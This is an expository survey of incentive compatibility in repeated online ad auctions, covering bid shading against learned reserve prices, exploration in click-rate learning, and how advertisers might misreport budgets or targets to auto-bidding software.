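If a platform uses past bids to set later prices, an advertiser can gain by bidding below its value even when each auction is truthful on its own. Feng, Liaw and Zhou (2024) distinguish two standards in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*. An auction is stage-wise incentive compatible if truthful bidding is best for an advertiser that cares only about the current round. It is globally incentive compatible if truthful bidding also maximizes the advertiser's total utility over all rounds. Applying Myerson's two conditions to each round guarantees only the stage-wise standard.

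Sellers often use past bids to set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they will sell. Suppose one advertiser bids without rivals in a long series of auctions, and its value for each ad is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. The seller assumes that the bids equal the advertiser's values and picks the reserve r that maximizes r times the share of past bids at or above r. The advertiser then wins whenever it bids at least r, and pays r.

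If the advertiser bids truthfully, the share of bids above a reserve of r is 1 − r, so the seller's average revenue per auction is r(1 − r), which is largest at r = $0.50. The advertiser wins half the auctions and gains an average of 25 cents in each one it wins, or 12.5 cents per auction overall. If it always bids half its value, its bids lie between $0 and $0.50, and the seller's best reserve is $0.25. The advertiser then wins the same auctions at half the price.

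| Advertiser's bid | Reserve | Auctions won | Advertiser's gain per auction | Seller's revenue per auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its value | $0.50 | 50% | $0.125 | $0.25 |
| Half its value | $0.25 | 50% | $0.25 | $0.125 |
| A tenth of its value | $0.05 | 50% | $0.35 | $0.025 |
| $0.01 whenever its value is higher | $0.01 | 99% | $0.49 | $0.01 |

The strategy in the last row comes from Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*. A value maximizer would prefer it to truthful bidding too, because it wins nearly twice as many auctions and never pays more than its value. The proof that value maximizers bid truthfully therefore needs the same premise as Myerson's theorem, that today's bid does not affect later auctions. (An auctioneer that revises its rules after seeing advertisers' reported targets creates a similar problem for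 auto-bidders.)

On ad exchanges, where advertisers choose precisely which users they want, a "nontrivial fraction" of auctions have only one bidder, according to *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013).

### Shading when there are rivals

Competition reduces the gain from shading but doesn't remove it. In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's main example, two bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the seller sets one reserve for both from their pooled bids. If both bid truthfully, the reserve is $0.50 and each gains 8.3 cents per auction. If one of them instead bids $0.378 whenever its value is between $0.378 and $0.667, and bids truthfully otherwise, the reserve falls to $0.378. The shading bidder's gain rises to 10.9 cents, and the seller's revenue falls from 41.7 to 38.3 cents. With no reserve the seller would earn 33.3 cents,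 so one bidder's shading removes about 40% of what the seller gains from having a reserve.

A small amount of this kind of shading is almost always profitable. To lower the reserve by 1 cent, the bidder bids $0.49 whenever its value is between $0.49 and $0.511. This happens in 2.1% of auctions and loses the bidder at most 2.1 cents in each, or at most 0.044 cents per auction on average. The bidder saves 1 cent whenever it pays the reserve, which it does when its value is above the reserve and its rival's is below. That happens in about a quarter of auctions, so the average saving is about 0.25 cents per auction. For a cut of ε in the reserve, the cost shrinks with ε² and the saving with ε, so the saving is larger when the cut is small enough. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh extend this argument to a wide range of value distributions.

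Some sellers set a separate reserve for each bidder, or go further and run Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction. That auction converts each bid b into a virtual value,

ψ(b) = b − (1 − F(b)) / f(b)

where F is the distribution of that bidder's bids and f is its density. The highest virtual value wins if it is above zero, and the winner pays its critical price. For truthful bids spread evenly between $0 and $1, the virtual value is 2b − 1, which is positive above the usual reserve of $0.50. An advertiser that shades changes its own F, and so changes the formula that scores its bids.

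Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions*, prove that an advertiser gains from multiplying all its bids by a number slightly below 1. This holds in second-price auctions with a reserve for each bidder, and for many value distributions in Myerson's auction. With n bidders and evenly spread values, the slope of the advertiser's utility in Myerson's auction, as the multiplier rises through 1, is

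−(2ⁿ − 1) / (n · 2ⁿ⁺¹)

This is −0.25 for one bidder, as in the table above, about −0.19 for two and −0.05 for ten. With two bidders, the best multiplier is almost zero because the truthful rival still faces its own reserve of $0.50. When the rival's value is below that reserve, the shading advertiser can win at a price near zero. It wins only a quarter of the auctions but gains about 19 cents per auction, compared with 8.3 cents for truthful bidding.

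If all bidders are alike and all of them shade, there is an equilibrium in which each bids

β(x) = the average of β₁(X) over values X of at least x

where β₁ is the bid it would place in a first-price auction without a reserve. For two bidders with evenly spread values, β₁ is half the value, so β(x) = (1 + x)/4. The seller then sees bids between $0.25 and $0.50, and its best reserve is $0.25, which excludes nobody. Each bidder gains 16.7 cents per auction, exactly what it would gain in a first-price auction without a reserve and twice what it would gain if everyone bid truthfully. A bidder with a value below a third of a dollar bids more than its value, because its low bids would otherwise tempt the seller to exclude them with a higher reserve.

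Abeille and colleagues assume that the seller always treats bids as values, that it knows the distribution of bids exactly, and that advertisers care about the distant future as much as the present. A seller that expected shading might choose a different rule. Still, the results show that applying the textbook auction to logged bids doesn't produce the predicted revenue.

### Learning to shade without knowing the seller's algorithm

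Multiplying every bid by the same number is a crude way to shade. Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, study a "thresholded" strategy, which leaves bids above the current reserve r alone and replaces the bid for a lower value x with

r · (1 − F(r)) / (1 − F(x))

where F(x) is the share of the advertiser's values below x. For the lone advertiser with evenly spread values and a reserve of $0.50, the new bid is 0.25/(1 − x). A value of $0 leads to a bid of $0.25, and a value of $0.40 to a bid of about $0.42.

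With these bids, the seller earns 25 cents per auction at any reserve from $0.25 to $0.50, the same as under truthful bidding. If it picks $0.25, the advertiser wins every auction at that price and gains 25 cents on average, twice what it gains by bidding truthfully. The advertiser loses money when its value is below $0.25, but the lower reserve more than makes up for this. The strategy relies on the seller choosing the lowest of these reserves, which the advertiser can encourage by making that one earn the seller very slightly more.

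Nedelec and colleagues also trained a small neural network to find a good bid for each value when the advertiser knows the seller's rule. A follow-up, *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues, 2021), drops the assumption that the advertiser knows the rule. The seller trains MyersonNet, the min-max network from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, on the bids it receives. The advertiser tries random variations of its strategy, lets the seller retrain, and moves towards the variations that gave it higher utility. The table shows one advertiser's average utility in both sets of experiments, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rivals who bid truthfully.

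| Seller's auction and advertiser's strategy | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 4 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-maximizing auction, truthful bids | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| Second price with personal reserves, known rule | 0.141 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| Myerson's auction, known rule | 0.246 | 0.131 | 0.079 |
| MyersonNet, unknown rule, one multiplier for all bids | 0.169 | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| MyersonNet, unknown rule, thresholded bids | 0.181 | 0.115 | 0.069 |

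MyersonNet satisfies both of Myerson's conditions in every round, but an advertiser facing three rivals could raise its utility by about 70% without knowing how the seller's network worked.

A strategic bidder's gains depend on the distribution of values. The seller used RegretNet, a network that also learns its payment rule, to sell two items to two bidders. A strategic bidder roughly doubled its utility, from 0.149 to 0.306, when values were evenly spread. When values followed an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few very high ones, its utility rose only from 0.504 to 0.574.

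In all these experiments only one bidder is strategic, and its rivals' behaviour never changes. That bidder also sees how a fully retrained auction responds to each strategy it tries, so it gets much cleaner feedback than it would on a live site. Most of the researchers worked at Criteo, a company that buys ads for its clients, so they had good reason to look for strategies that help buyers.

### Giving each bid less influence

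If thousands of advertisers supply the bids that determine a price, one of them can hardly change it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* bounds how far a bidder can lower a learned price by changing m of the N bids used to learn it. For several types of value distribution, the possible reduction goes to zero as N grows.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, use competition differently. In their model, the items are either all high quality or all low quality, and bidders know which, but the seller does not. The reserve starts low and rises permanently as soon as anyone bids above a threshold. A bidder with a high value would like to keep the reserve low, but with enough rivals, one of them will soon cross the threshold anyway. In an example with 20 bidders, each taking part in about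 one auction in 20, the seller's revenue rose from 0.755 to 0.935 per round over 6,800 rounds. A bidder could gain at most 0.009 per round of participation by misreporting, compared with a utility of about 0.335.

These results are less helpful in small markets, where reserves matter most. Nedelec and colleagues cite a finding that the median online ad auction has six participants. A platform can enlarge the pool by combining different kinds of ad space, but Kanoria and Nazerzadeh point out that this worsens the estimates because the pooled bids no longer represent any one kind well. And when each advertiser has a personal reserve based on its own bids, that advertiser supplies all the data used to set the reserve, however many rivals it has.

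### Relying on advertisers' impatience

A buyer that shades its bids now to get lower prices later has to give up some purchases, so it will not shade if it cares much less about the future than the present. Amin and colleagues model this with a discount factor γ, so that a dollar gained t rounds from now counts as γᵗ dollars. They compare a seller's revenue with what the seller would earn by offering the best fixed price to a truthful buyer, and ask whether the average loss per round approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows.

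If a buyer values future rounds as much as the current one, a seller cannot learn to earn nearly as much as it would if it knew the buyer's value. When the seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance, the buyer is in effect choosing from a menu of purchases and total payments, as it would in a single sale. Suppose the buyer has one fixed value, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. By Myerson's theorem, no menu earns more than 25 cents per round on average, while a seller that knew the value would earn 50 cents. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* states that for some distribution of values, the seller loses at least a twelfth of the sum of the discount factors, which is T/12 over T rounds with a fully patient buyer.

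A simple algorithm works when the buyer is impatient. The seller starts at the highest possible price and lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal. By refusing, the buyer misses a purchase and lowers the future price only slightly. Amin and colleagues show how low the price can go before the buyer starts accepting. For 10,000 rounds, their formula sets the reduction at about 1% per refusal. If the buyer's discount factors add up to 10 rounds, it accepts by the time the price falls to about 91% of its value. If they add up to 100 rounds, it may keep refusing until the price falls to about 50%. For buyers whose values never change, later algorithms reduce the seller's total loss over T rounds to the order of log log T, the lowest possible, according to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019).

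Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning*, add a delay to the seller's learning. The seller sets a personal reserve for each of several bidders, based on the features of the ad space, and updates its estimates only at the start of each episode. Each episode is twice as long as the one before, so bidders wait longer and longer to benefit from a false bid. The seller also learns only from who won, not from the bids. Shading a bid by a few cents therefore affects later reserves only if it changes the outcome of an auction, in which case the bidder loses ad space it wanted.

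Whether a delay deters lying depends heavily on how patient the advertiser is. Suppose a lie has no effect for 1,000 auctions and then raises the advertiser's gain by at most $1 in every later auction. If each auction counts 1% less than the one before, the lie is worth at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰/0.01, or about 0.4 cents. If each auction counts 0.01% less, the limit is about $9,000. Even an advertiser that discounts the future by a steep 10% a day is in the second group if it enters 1,000 auctions a day. In Golrezaei and colleagues' bound, the part of the seller's loss due to strategic bidding is proportional to 1/log²(1/γ), where γ is the weight of each auction relative to the one before. That part is about 10,000 times as large in the second case as in the first.

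Both teams justify the assumption that advertisers are impatient with the example of retargeting, in which an advertiser shows ads to people who recently visited its site. A visitor's interest fades within days, so the advertiser wants that ad shown soon. But a shop with a steady stream of visitors will have equally valuable visitors next month, and would benefit from lower prices then. Impatience is more plausible for a campaign with an end date, such as one for a film launch. Nedelec and colleagues call the assumption an artificial asymmetry between bidders and seller.

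A seller can also make lying more expensive by occasionally charging a random price. If the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, an advertiser that bids b instead of its value v loses (v − b)²/2 on average in that round. Bidding $0.40 with a value of $0.80 costs 8 cents, while misreporting by one cent costs almost nothing. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) combines random prices with secrecy. The seller learns only from a few rounds that it chooses privately, so an advertiser doesn't know whether a given bid will affect later prices. Bids then stay close to values in every Nash equilibrium, provided all buyers discount the future.

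This guarantee is stronger than most, because earlier results often covered only one type of strategic behavior. However, if the seller posts random prices in a share ε of the T rounds, its revenue loss includes a term proportional to εT, so for a fixed ε this part of the loss per round never shrinks. The running time also grows like T/ε raised to a power of order 1/ε², which is around 100 for ε = 0.1. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, Huh and Kandasamy prove that no algorithm can avoid a steep increase of this kind, even when every buyer is truthful.

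### Setting a reserve from rivals' bids

A seller doesn't need impatient advertisers if it sets each one's reserve using the other advertisers' bids. In the example with a shared reserve, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's method would set A's reserve from B's past bids and B's reserve from A's. A then can't lower its own reserve by shading its bids. The researchers prove that truthful bidding is an equilibrium after any history, even if bidders don't discount the future. The seller can get within a fraction ε of the best fixed reserve's revenue by using a number of past rounds proportional to log(1/ε)/ε².

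Truthful bidding is A's best strategy only if the item must go to the highest bidder or to nobody. If the seller instead removes everyone below their personal reserve and sells to the highest bidder left, A can gain by raising B's reserve. For example, suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and A bids $1 whenever its value is above $0.50 and truthfully otherwise. B's reserve rises to $1, which shuts B out. A then wins every auction in which its value is at least $0.50, pays $0.50, and gains an average of 12.5 cents per auction, compared with 8.3 cents from bidding truthfully.

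The method also needs rivals with similar values. If A is a large brand that values each ad at about $10 and its rivals value them at about $1, their bids are of little use for estimating what A would pay. If an advertiser has no rivals, the seller has no bids to use. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh show that when bidders differ slightly, the lost revenue grows only with the square of the difference. Nedelec and colleagues reply that a personal reserve is most valuable to the seller in a market with one dominant buyer.

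Yahoo used a rougher version of the idea in a large field experiment on reserve prices. Ostrovsky and Schwarz dropped the highest bid in each auction when they estimated the distribution of values. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh note that Ostrovsky and Schwarz did not formally analyse how this affected advertisers' incentives.

### Click rates learned from the ads people see

Bids can affect later auctions even if the platform never trains on them. A platform learns an ad's click rate by showing the ad, and bids help decide which ads it shows.

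Suppose advertiser A values a click at $3 and has a true click rate of 10%, but the platform estimates 5%. The best rival ad has a score of 0.20. If A bids truthfully, its score is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so it loses, and the platform never finds out that its estimate is wrong. If A bids $5, it wins with a score of 0.25 and pays 0.20/0.05 = $4 per click, losing 10 cents per showing. If the platform corrects its estimate after 1,000 showings, A has lost $100, but it can then return to its truthful bid, win with a score of 0.30, and pay $2 per click, gaining 10 cents per showing. A recovers its loss after another 1,000 showings and profits from then on.

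An advertiser also benefits when the platform overestimates its click rate. In an example from Feng and colleagues, two ads each have a true click rate of 50%, and their advertisers value a click at $1 and $2. The second advertiser wins and should pay $1 per click, but it pays 62.5 cents if the platform estimates its ad's click rate at 80%.

The usual way to avoid ignoring a good ad is to give the benefit of the doubt to ads with little data. The upper-confidence-bound method, or UCB, scores each ad with its observed click rate plus a bonus,

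√( 3 log T / (2N) )

where N is the number of times the platform has shown the ad. Over a million rounds, an ad with 10,000 showings gets a bonus of about 4.6 percentage points. With critical prices, the resulting auction is truthful for an advertiser that considers only the current round. But today's bid still affects who gets shown, and therefore every later estimate and bonus, so the auction isn't truthful over the whole sequence.

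Requiring truthfulness over the whole sequence of auctions increases the loss from not knowing the click rates. Feng and colleagues report two earlier results. Devanur and Kakade found in 2009 that if truthful bidding must be best whatever clicks occur, the platform's total revenue loss over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins showed in 2014 that any deterministic auction of this kind must lose at least that much in total value. Without the requirement, the loss can be as low as √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a loss of 10,000 with the requirement and 1,000 without it.

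The larger exponent comes from separating learning from bidding. Suppose the platform shows ads in a fixed rotation for M rounds, regardless of bids, and then uses the estimates from those rounds in every later auction. The loss during the rotation is about M. The estimates have errors of about 1/√M, which add a loss of about T/√M over the remaining rounds. The total loss, M + T/√M, is smallest when M is about T^(2/3), and it is then also about T^(2/3). A platform that kept learning from later auctions would have smaller errors, but bids would then influence what it learned. A randomized design from 2015 reduces the loss to √T when advertisers' values are random draws.

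Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that UCB earns the platform more than it would get if it knew every click rate, provided that each advertiser's value per click never changes and one ad is clearly the best. The advantage grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The runner-up seldom wins, so it keeps a large exploration bonus, and the winner pays more than the true critical price because it has to beat that inflated score. To handle advertisers that plan ahead, Feng and colleagues add an initial phase in which the platform shows all ads in turn for free until the data make one ad the clear leader. This version is truthful over the whole sequence and also beats the known-rates revenue. The result covers one slot and fixed click rates.

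Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, study a platform that buys services from producers with private costs and has to learn how valuable each producer is. As in ad auctions, the platform observes only the producers it selects. A fixed exploration phase gives exact truthfulness and a loss of order T^(2/3), as with click rates. In a compromise design, the platform calculates payments only from the exploration data but keeps learning which producer to select. This reduces the loss to order √T, and the average gain from lying is at most of order T^(−1/4) per round, provided that the best choice is usually clear. For a million rounds, that is about 3 cents per round when costs range from $0 to $1, before constants and logarithmic factors, so a small incentive to lie remains. Producers in this model also submit one bid for the entire sequence, while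 advertisers can change theirs at any time.

Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a 2026 design for choosing among language-model providers relies on its estimates being independent of bids, even though bids help decide which providers it explores.

### A rank network that retrains on logged bids

None of these theorems covers a rank network like Deep GSP's, which was retrained on new logs every 15 minutes, so what follows is inference. A bid could affect the advertiser's later prices because the bid appears in the training data and because it influences which ads people see and click. Zhang and colleagues' monotonicity and pricing tests held the network fixed, so they don't measure either effect.

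The first effect could work like a learned reserve price. Suppose Deep GSP multiplies A's bid by 0.10 and the next ad scores 0.24. A's critical price is then $2.40, and A has been bidding far more than that. Training the network for revenue could lower A's multiplier to 0.08, which would raise the critical price to $3.00 and still let A win. Myerson's auction handicaps strong bidders similarly, and the MyersonNet experiments show that a bidder can profit by appearing weaker. If the platform trains for clicks or sales instead, high bids probably affect later prices less, and could raise or lower them.

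Most advertisers on a site as large as Taobao supply a tiny share of the logs, which limits what they can gain. But the network's inputs include the product's price and the advertiser's budget, so it can treat narrow groups of ads differently. A shop that places most of the bids in its niche could noticeably influence its own multiplier.

Frequent retraining also removes the protection that a delay provides. An advertiser that discounts the future by 10% a day discounts it by only about 0.1% over 15 minutes. It can also experiment quickly. The two-item experiments with RegretNet sampled 1,800 sets of bid multipliers, and bidding software could test that many in 19 days by trying one set per 15-minute update. The results would be much noisier on a live site, because rivals and shoppers change their behaviour too.

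A platform could adapt the idea of setting reserves from rivals' bids by dividing advertisers into groups and scoring each group with a network trained only on the other groups' logs. A's bids would then never train the network that scores A. But the platform would need several networks, and each would be trained on less data about the ads it scores. A's bids would also still train the networks that score its rivals in other groups, so A might overbid to lower their scores, as in the auction that removes bidders below their personal reserves.

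## When advertisers report targets to an automated bidder

According to *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (2025), the vast majority of advertisers now use auto-bidders that maximize value subject to a minimum return. These advertisers must decide whether to be truthful about the budget or target they report.

### From a target to a bid

Suppose a shop reports a target of $10 per sale, meaning it will pay at most $10 per sale on average. For each auction, the software predicts the chance that showing the ad leads to a sale. Its bid is this chance multiplied by a factor, in dollars per expected sale, that is the same in every auction. The table shows three auctions with one slot each.

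| Auction | Predicted chance of a sale | Critical price | Cost per expected sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| 2 | 5% | $0.60 | $12.00 |
| 3 | 4% | $0.90 | $22.50 |

With a factor of $10, the software bids $1.00, $0.50 and $0.40, and wins only the first auction. With a factor of $15, it wins the first two and pays $1.10 for 0.15 expected sales, or $7.33 per sale. To win all three, it would need a factor above $22.50 and would pay $10.53 per sale, which is over the target. Any factor between $12 and $22.50 is therefore equally good, and the best choice.

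The software doesn't know the prices in advance, so it raises the factor when the average cost is below the target and lowers it when the cost is above. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) lists feedback controllers of this kind among the popular methods in the industry. With a budget, the software lowers the factor when it is spending too fast. Both cases fit one problem:

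maximize Σ x_j · v_j, subject to Σ x_j · p_j ≤ B + T · Σ x_j · v_j

Here x_j is 1 if the ad wins auction j and 0 if it loses, v_j is the expected number of sales, p_j is the price, B is the budget and T is the target cost per sale. An advertiser with only a budget has T = 0, and one with only a target has B = 0.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that if each auction is truthful for utility maximizers, a common factor is the best strategy or very close to it. The software can't change the price of an ad it wins, so it should buy the cheapest sales first, which a common factor does. A factor equal to the advertiser's value per sale gives the highest profit. But *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) points out that this factor usually isn't the best one for an advertiser that wants the most value at a given return.

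*Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that advertisers would have reason to overstate their targets if the software simply bid the target. Because the target limits only the average cost, bidding above it can win more sales without breaking the limit. Software that raises bids above the target by itself removes this reason to lie.

Li and colleagues prove that value maximizers do best by reporting their true targets only if the average cost per sale equals the reported target and a higher target never brings fewer sales. For utility maximizers, a higher target must also never reduce profit, which is much harder to guarantee. Suppose a sale is worth $20 to an advertiser, a target of $10 brings 100 sales, and a target of $15 brings 150. The profit is $1,000 at the lower target and $750 at the higher one, so the advertiser will report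 $10 even if it would accept $15. If the platform doesn't know the value of a sale, only trivial designs are truthful for utility maximizers.

### When a stricter target wins more sales

These conditions treat the rivals' bids as fixed, but in practice the rivals' software also reacts when an advertiser changes its report. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) model this as a two-stage game in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*. The advertisers first report their budgets or targets, and then the auto-bidders adjust their bids until none can win more value within its limit. An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if, in every such equilibrium, an advertiser gets at least as much value from a truthful report as from any other.

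Second-price auctions fail this test. In one of the examples (with dollar amounts multiplied by ten here), two advertisers compete for three batches of searches. Advertiser 1 will pay up to $6 per sale on average, and advertiser 2 up to $7.

| Batch | Expected sales for advertiser 1 | Expected sales for advertiser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 13 |
| C | 20 | 100 |

If both advertisers report truthfully, the software can settle at a factor of $10 for advertiser 1 and $23.80 for advertiser 2. Advertiser 1 then bids $400 for batch A and wins it at its rival's bid of $238, or $5.95 per sale. It bids $300 for B and loses to advertiser 2's bid of $309.40. Winning B as well would raise its average to $7.82 per sale, so its software doesn't raise the factor. Advertiser 2 wins B and C at an average of $4.42 per sale, and can't add A without raising that average to $7.32.

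If advertiser 1 reports $4 instead, the software can settle at factors of $16 and $12. Advertiser 1 now wins both A and B, so it gets 70 sales instead of 40 and pays $3.94 per sale.

The stricter target helps because it makes the old division of the batches unstable. Suppose advertiser 1 reports $4 and wins only A. Advertiser 2's factor can then be at most $16, or A would cost advertiser 1 more than $4 per sale. For advertiser 2 to win B, its factor must be more than 30/13 (about 2.3) times advertiser 1's, so advertiser 1's factor must be below $7. But with advertiser 1's factor that low, advertiser 2 could afford all three batches at about $5 per sale, so its software would raise its bids.

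An advertiser can also gain by understating its budget. In another of the paper's examples, an advertiser that reports a budget of 10 instead of 20 increases the value it wins from 42.1 to 72.1.

### Which auctions reward a truthful report

Alimohammadi and colleagues reach the same verdicts for budgets and for targets.

| Auction | How the software bids | Is a truthful report always best? |
|---|---|---|
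| Second price | Common factor | No |
| Other truthful auctions that always sell, treat bidders alike and depend only on the ratios of bids | Common factor | No |
| First price | Best bid in each auction | No |
| First price | Common factor | Yes |

For two advertisers with budgets, one equation shows when a truthful report fails. Let r be advertiser 2's factor divided by advertiser 1's. Advertiser 1 wins every search that is worth more than r times as much to it as to advertiser 2, so a higher r means that it wins less. Under second prices, each advertiser's spending equals the other's factor times the other's value for the searches it wins. Dividing one budget by the other gives

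B₁/B₂ = r · S₂(r)/S₁(r)

where S₂ is advertiser 2's value for the searches that advertiser 1 wins, and S₁ is advertiser 1's value for the searches that advertiser 2 wins. As r rises, S₂/S₁ falls. If it falls more slowly than r rises, the right-hand side grows with r over that range, so a larger budget for advertiser 1 can go with a higher r and fewer searches.

This can't happen if the advertisers' values are aligned closely enough. It is sufficient that the searches can be ordered so that advertiser 2's value never falls and the ratio of advertiser 1's value to advertiser 2's rises at a slowing rate. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have less reason to misreport when they compete intensely for every search. Two running-shoe shops probably come closer to meeting this condition than a shoe shop and a hotel.

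First-price auctions with a common factor pass the test for a simpler reason, at least for targets. An advertiser that pays its own bid pays its factor for each expected sale, so the factor equals the target. Each rival's factor then depends only on that rival's own target and doesn't change when another advertiser changes its report. In the three-batch example, advertiser 1 reports truthfully, bids $240, $180 and $120, and wins A and B.

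But it would win the same two batches if it reported $4, and would pay $280 instead of $420. The definition counts only the value an advertiser wins within its limit, so it ignores this saving. Wilkens and colleagues assume that a value maximizer prefers the cheaper of two equally good outcomes, and such an advertiser would still understate its target. Advertisers might also split a campaign into several with different targets to avoid the common factor.

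### Pessimistic and optimistic advertisers

In the three-batch example, advertiser 1 might have won the same 70 sales by truthfully reporting a target of $6, because factors of $16 and $12 also form an equilibrium at that target. Whether lying helps advertiser 1 depends on which equilibrium the software reaches.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that the original definition compares the worst outcome of a truthful report with the best outcome of a false one. They propose two fairer comparisons. A risk-averse advertiser compares the worst outcomes of the two reports, and an optimistic advertiser compares the best outcomes. Both comparisons cover only reports at or below the true target, because a higher report could make the advertiser overspend.

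Working through all the equilibria with a common factor for each advertiser gives these possibilities for advertiser 1:

| Reported target | Possible numbers of sales | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 (true) | 0, 40 or 70 | 0 | 70 |
| $4 | 0 or 70 | 0 | 70 |

Advertiser 1 wins nothing if, for example, its software bids $4 per expected sale and advertiser 2's bids $17. Batch A would then cost advertiser 1 $4.25 per sale, above its reported target. Alimohammadi and colleagues state that winning A and B is the only outcome after a report of $4, but they assume factors of at least $10 in these units. Liaw and Zhu allow any factor down to the reported target, and under either of their comparisons, advertiser 1 gains nothing by reporting $4. If it currently wins 40 sales, falsely reporting $4 could leave it with either 70 sales or none.

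Liaw and Zhu prove that second-price auctions pass both tests for advertisers with targets. The proof covers any number of advertisers if the software can choose each bid separately, but only two if it must use a common factor for all bids. With separate bids, the proof relies on equilibria in which the winner of each search bids an unlimited amount. Such a bid doesn't raise the winner's price in a second-price auction, and it stops anyone else from winning the search, but real software is unlikely to bid this way.

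The results don't cover budgets. An auto-bidder with only a budget can bid arbitrarily low, so an advertiser wins everything in its best equilibrium, where its rivals bid zero, and nothing in its worst. Neither outcome depends on the budget the advertiser reports, so comparing best equilibria or worst equilibria does little to show whether it should report its budget truthfully.

### How rivals' software reacts

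In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang start from one equilibrium rather than comparing the best or worst ones. They change one advertiser's target and let every auto-bidder adjust its factor step by step until the market settles again. In a randomly generated market with five bidders and ten ad spaces sold in second-price auctions, one bidder lowers its target cost per sale by 5% and ends up with more value.

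Each bidder has a colour in the graph of this example. Orange, the bidder that changes its target, starts out tied with Green for space 8, so each wins it part of the time.

1. Orange is now over its target, so its software lowers its bids.
2. Green could win all of space 8 but can't afford it, so Green lowers its bids as well. Purple is tied with Green for space 7 and does the same.
3. These lower bids reduce the prices that Blue pays. Blue now has room under its target and bids more.
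4. Blue's higher bids make other spaces more expensive for Purple and Green. Purple leaves more of space 7 to Green, and Green balances its costs by leaving more of space 8 to Orange.
5. Blue takes part of space 7 from Green, and Green takes back part of space 8. Orange keeps some of its gain.

The reaction spreads because the runner-up's bid sets the winner's price. This is the same feature that makes a single second-price auction truthful.

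Li and Tang also used logs from a large ad platform, with 85,596 bidders and 3.1 million ad spaces. They chose 60 bidders of different sizes, changed one bidder's target at a time by 2% or 4%, and computed the new equilibrium. Some bidders gained value after a 2% cut in their target cost. A quarter of the bidders gained or lost more than 15% of their value after a 4% change. The largest gain was 45% and the largest loss was 46%.

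These are simulated reactions to real bidding data, and they don't show that advertisers misreport on purpose. The logs also include only the bidders that reached the final stage of each auction. Li and Tang say that cases where a stricter target helps are not hard to find but are infrequent.

An advertiser would also struggle to recognize such a case. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every bidder's target by 1%, about 3% of the results for the top 4,000 bidders changed by more than 20%, while the platform's revenue hardly changed. An advertiser that cut its target and won 20% more sales therefore couldn't easily tell whether the cut caused the increase.

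### What platforms know about real targets

Recent field tests show how widely platforms use reported targets. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) describes a 22-day test on Taobao with 300,000 advertisers that set a target return on ad spending. *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (2026) describes a test on AliExpress, where advertisers set a budget and a target return that the platform checks over seven-day windows. Both tests evaluate the software by the targets advertisers reported, so they can't show whether those targets were true.

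Platforms may also treat a target as approximate. *HOB* (2025), which tests bidding software on such campaigns, measures success partly by the share of ads that reach at least 70% of their target return. If an advertiser needs $3 of sales for each dollar spent but expects to get only 70% of what it asks for, it should ask for about $4.29. This exaggeration follows from Li and colleagues' condition that the delivered cost must match the report, and it doesn't depend on rivals.

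Advertisers manipulate the number of campaigns they run. Li and Tang report that advertisers create many near-identical copies of a campaign to smooth out unstable results. Early in a campaign, when predictions are noisy, the copies also raise the advertiser's effective bid, because the copy with the most optimistic prediction bids the most. Some platforms now limit the number of campaigns per advertiser or remove similar ones.

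### When the advertiser doubts the auctioneer

An advertiser that wants the highest profit does better reporting a target than a classic bid equal to its value per sale if it expects the auctioneer to change the rules after seeing its report. Mehta and Perlroth (2023) show this in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*. In their model, the auctioneer announces a second-price auction with a reserve price. The advertiser chooses between a classic bid and a target, and the auctioneer may then change the reserve before running the auction.

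Suppose a sale is worth $8 to the advertiser, and the lowest price that would win each sale is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. With a reliable auctioneer and no reserve, the advertiser bids $8, wins 80% of the sales at an average price of $4, and gains an average of $3.20 per sale on offer. If it expects the auctioneer to change the reserve, its best choices are as follows.

| | Classic bid of $4 | Target of $4 |
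|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer's new reserve | $4 | None |
| Sales won | 40% | 80% |
| Average price | $4 | $4 |
| Advertiser's gain per sale on offer | $1.60 | $3.20 |
| Auctioneer's revenue per sale on offer | $1.60 | $3.20 |

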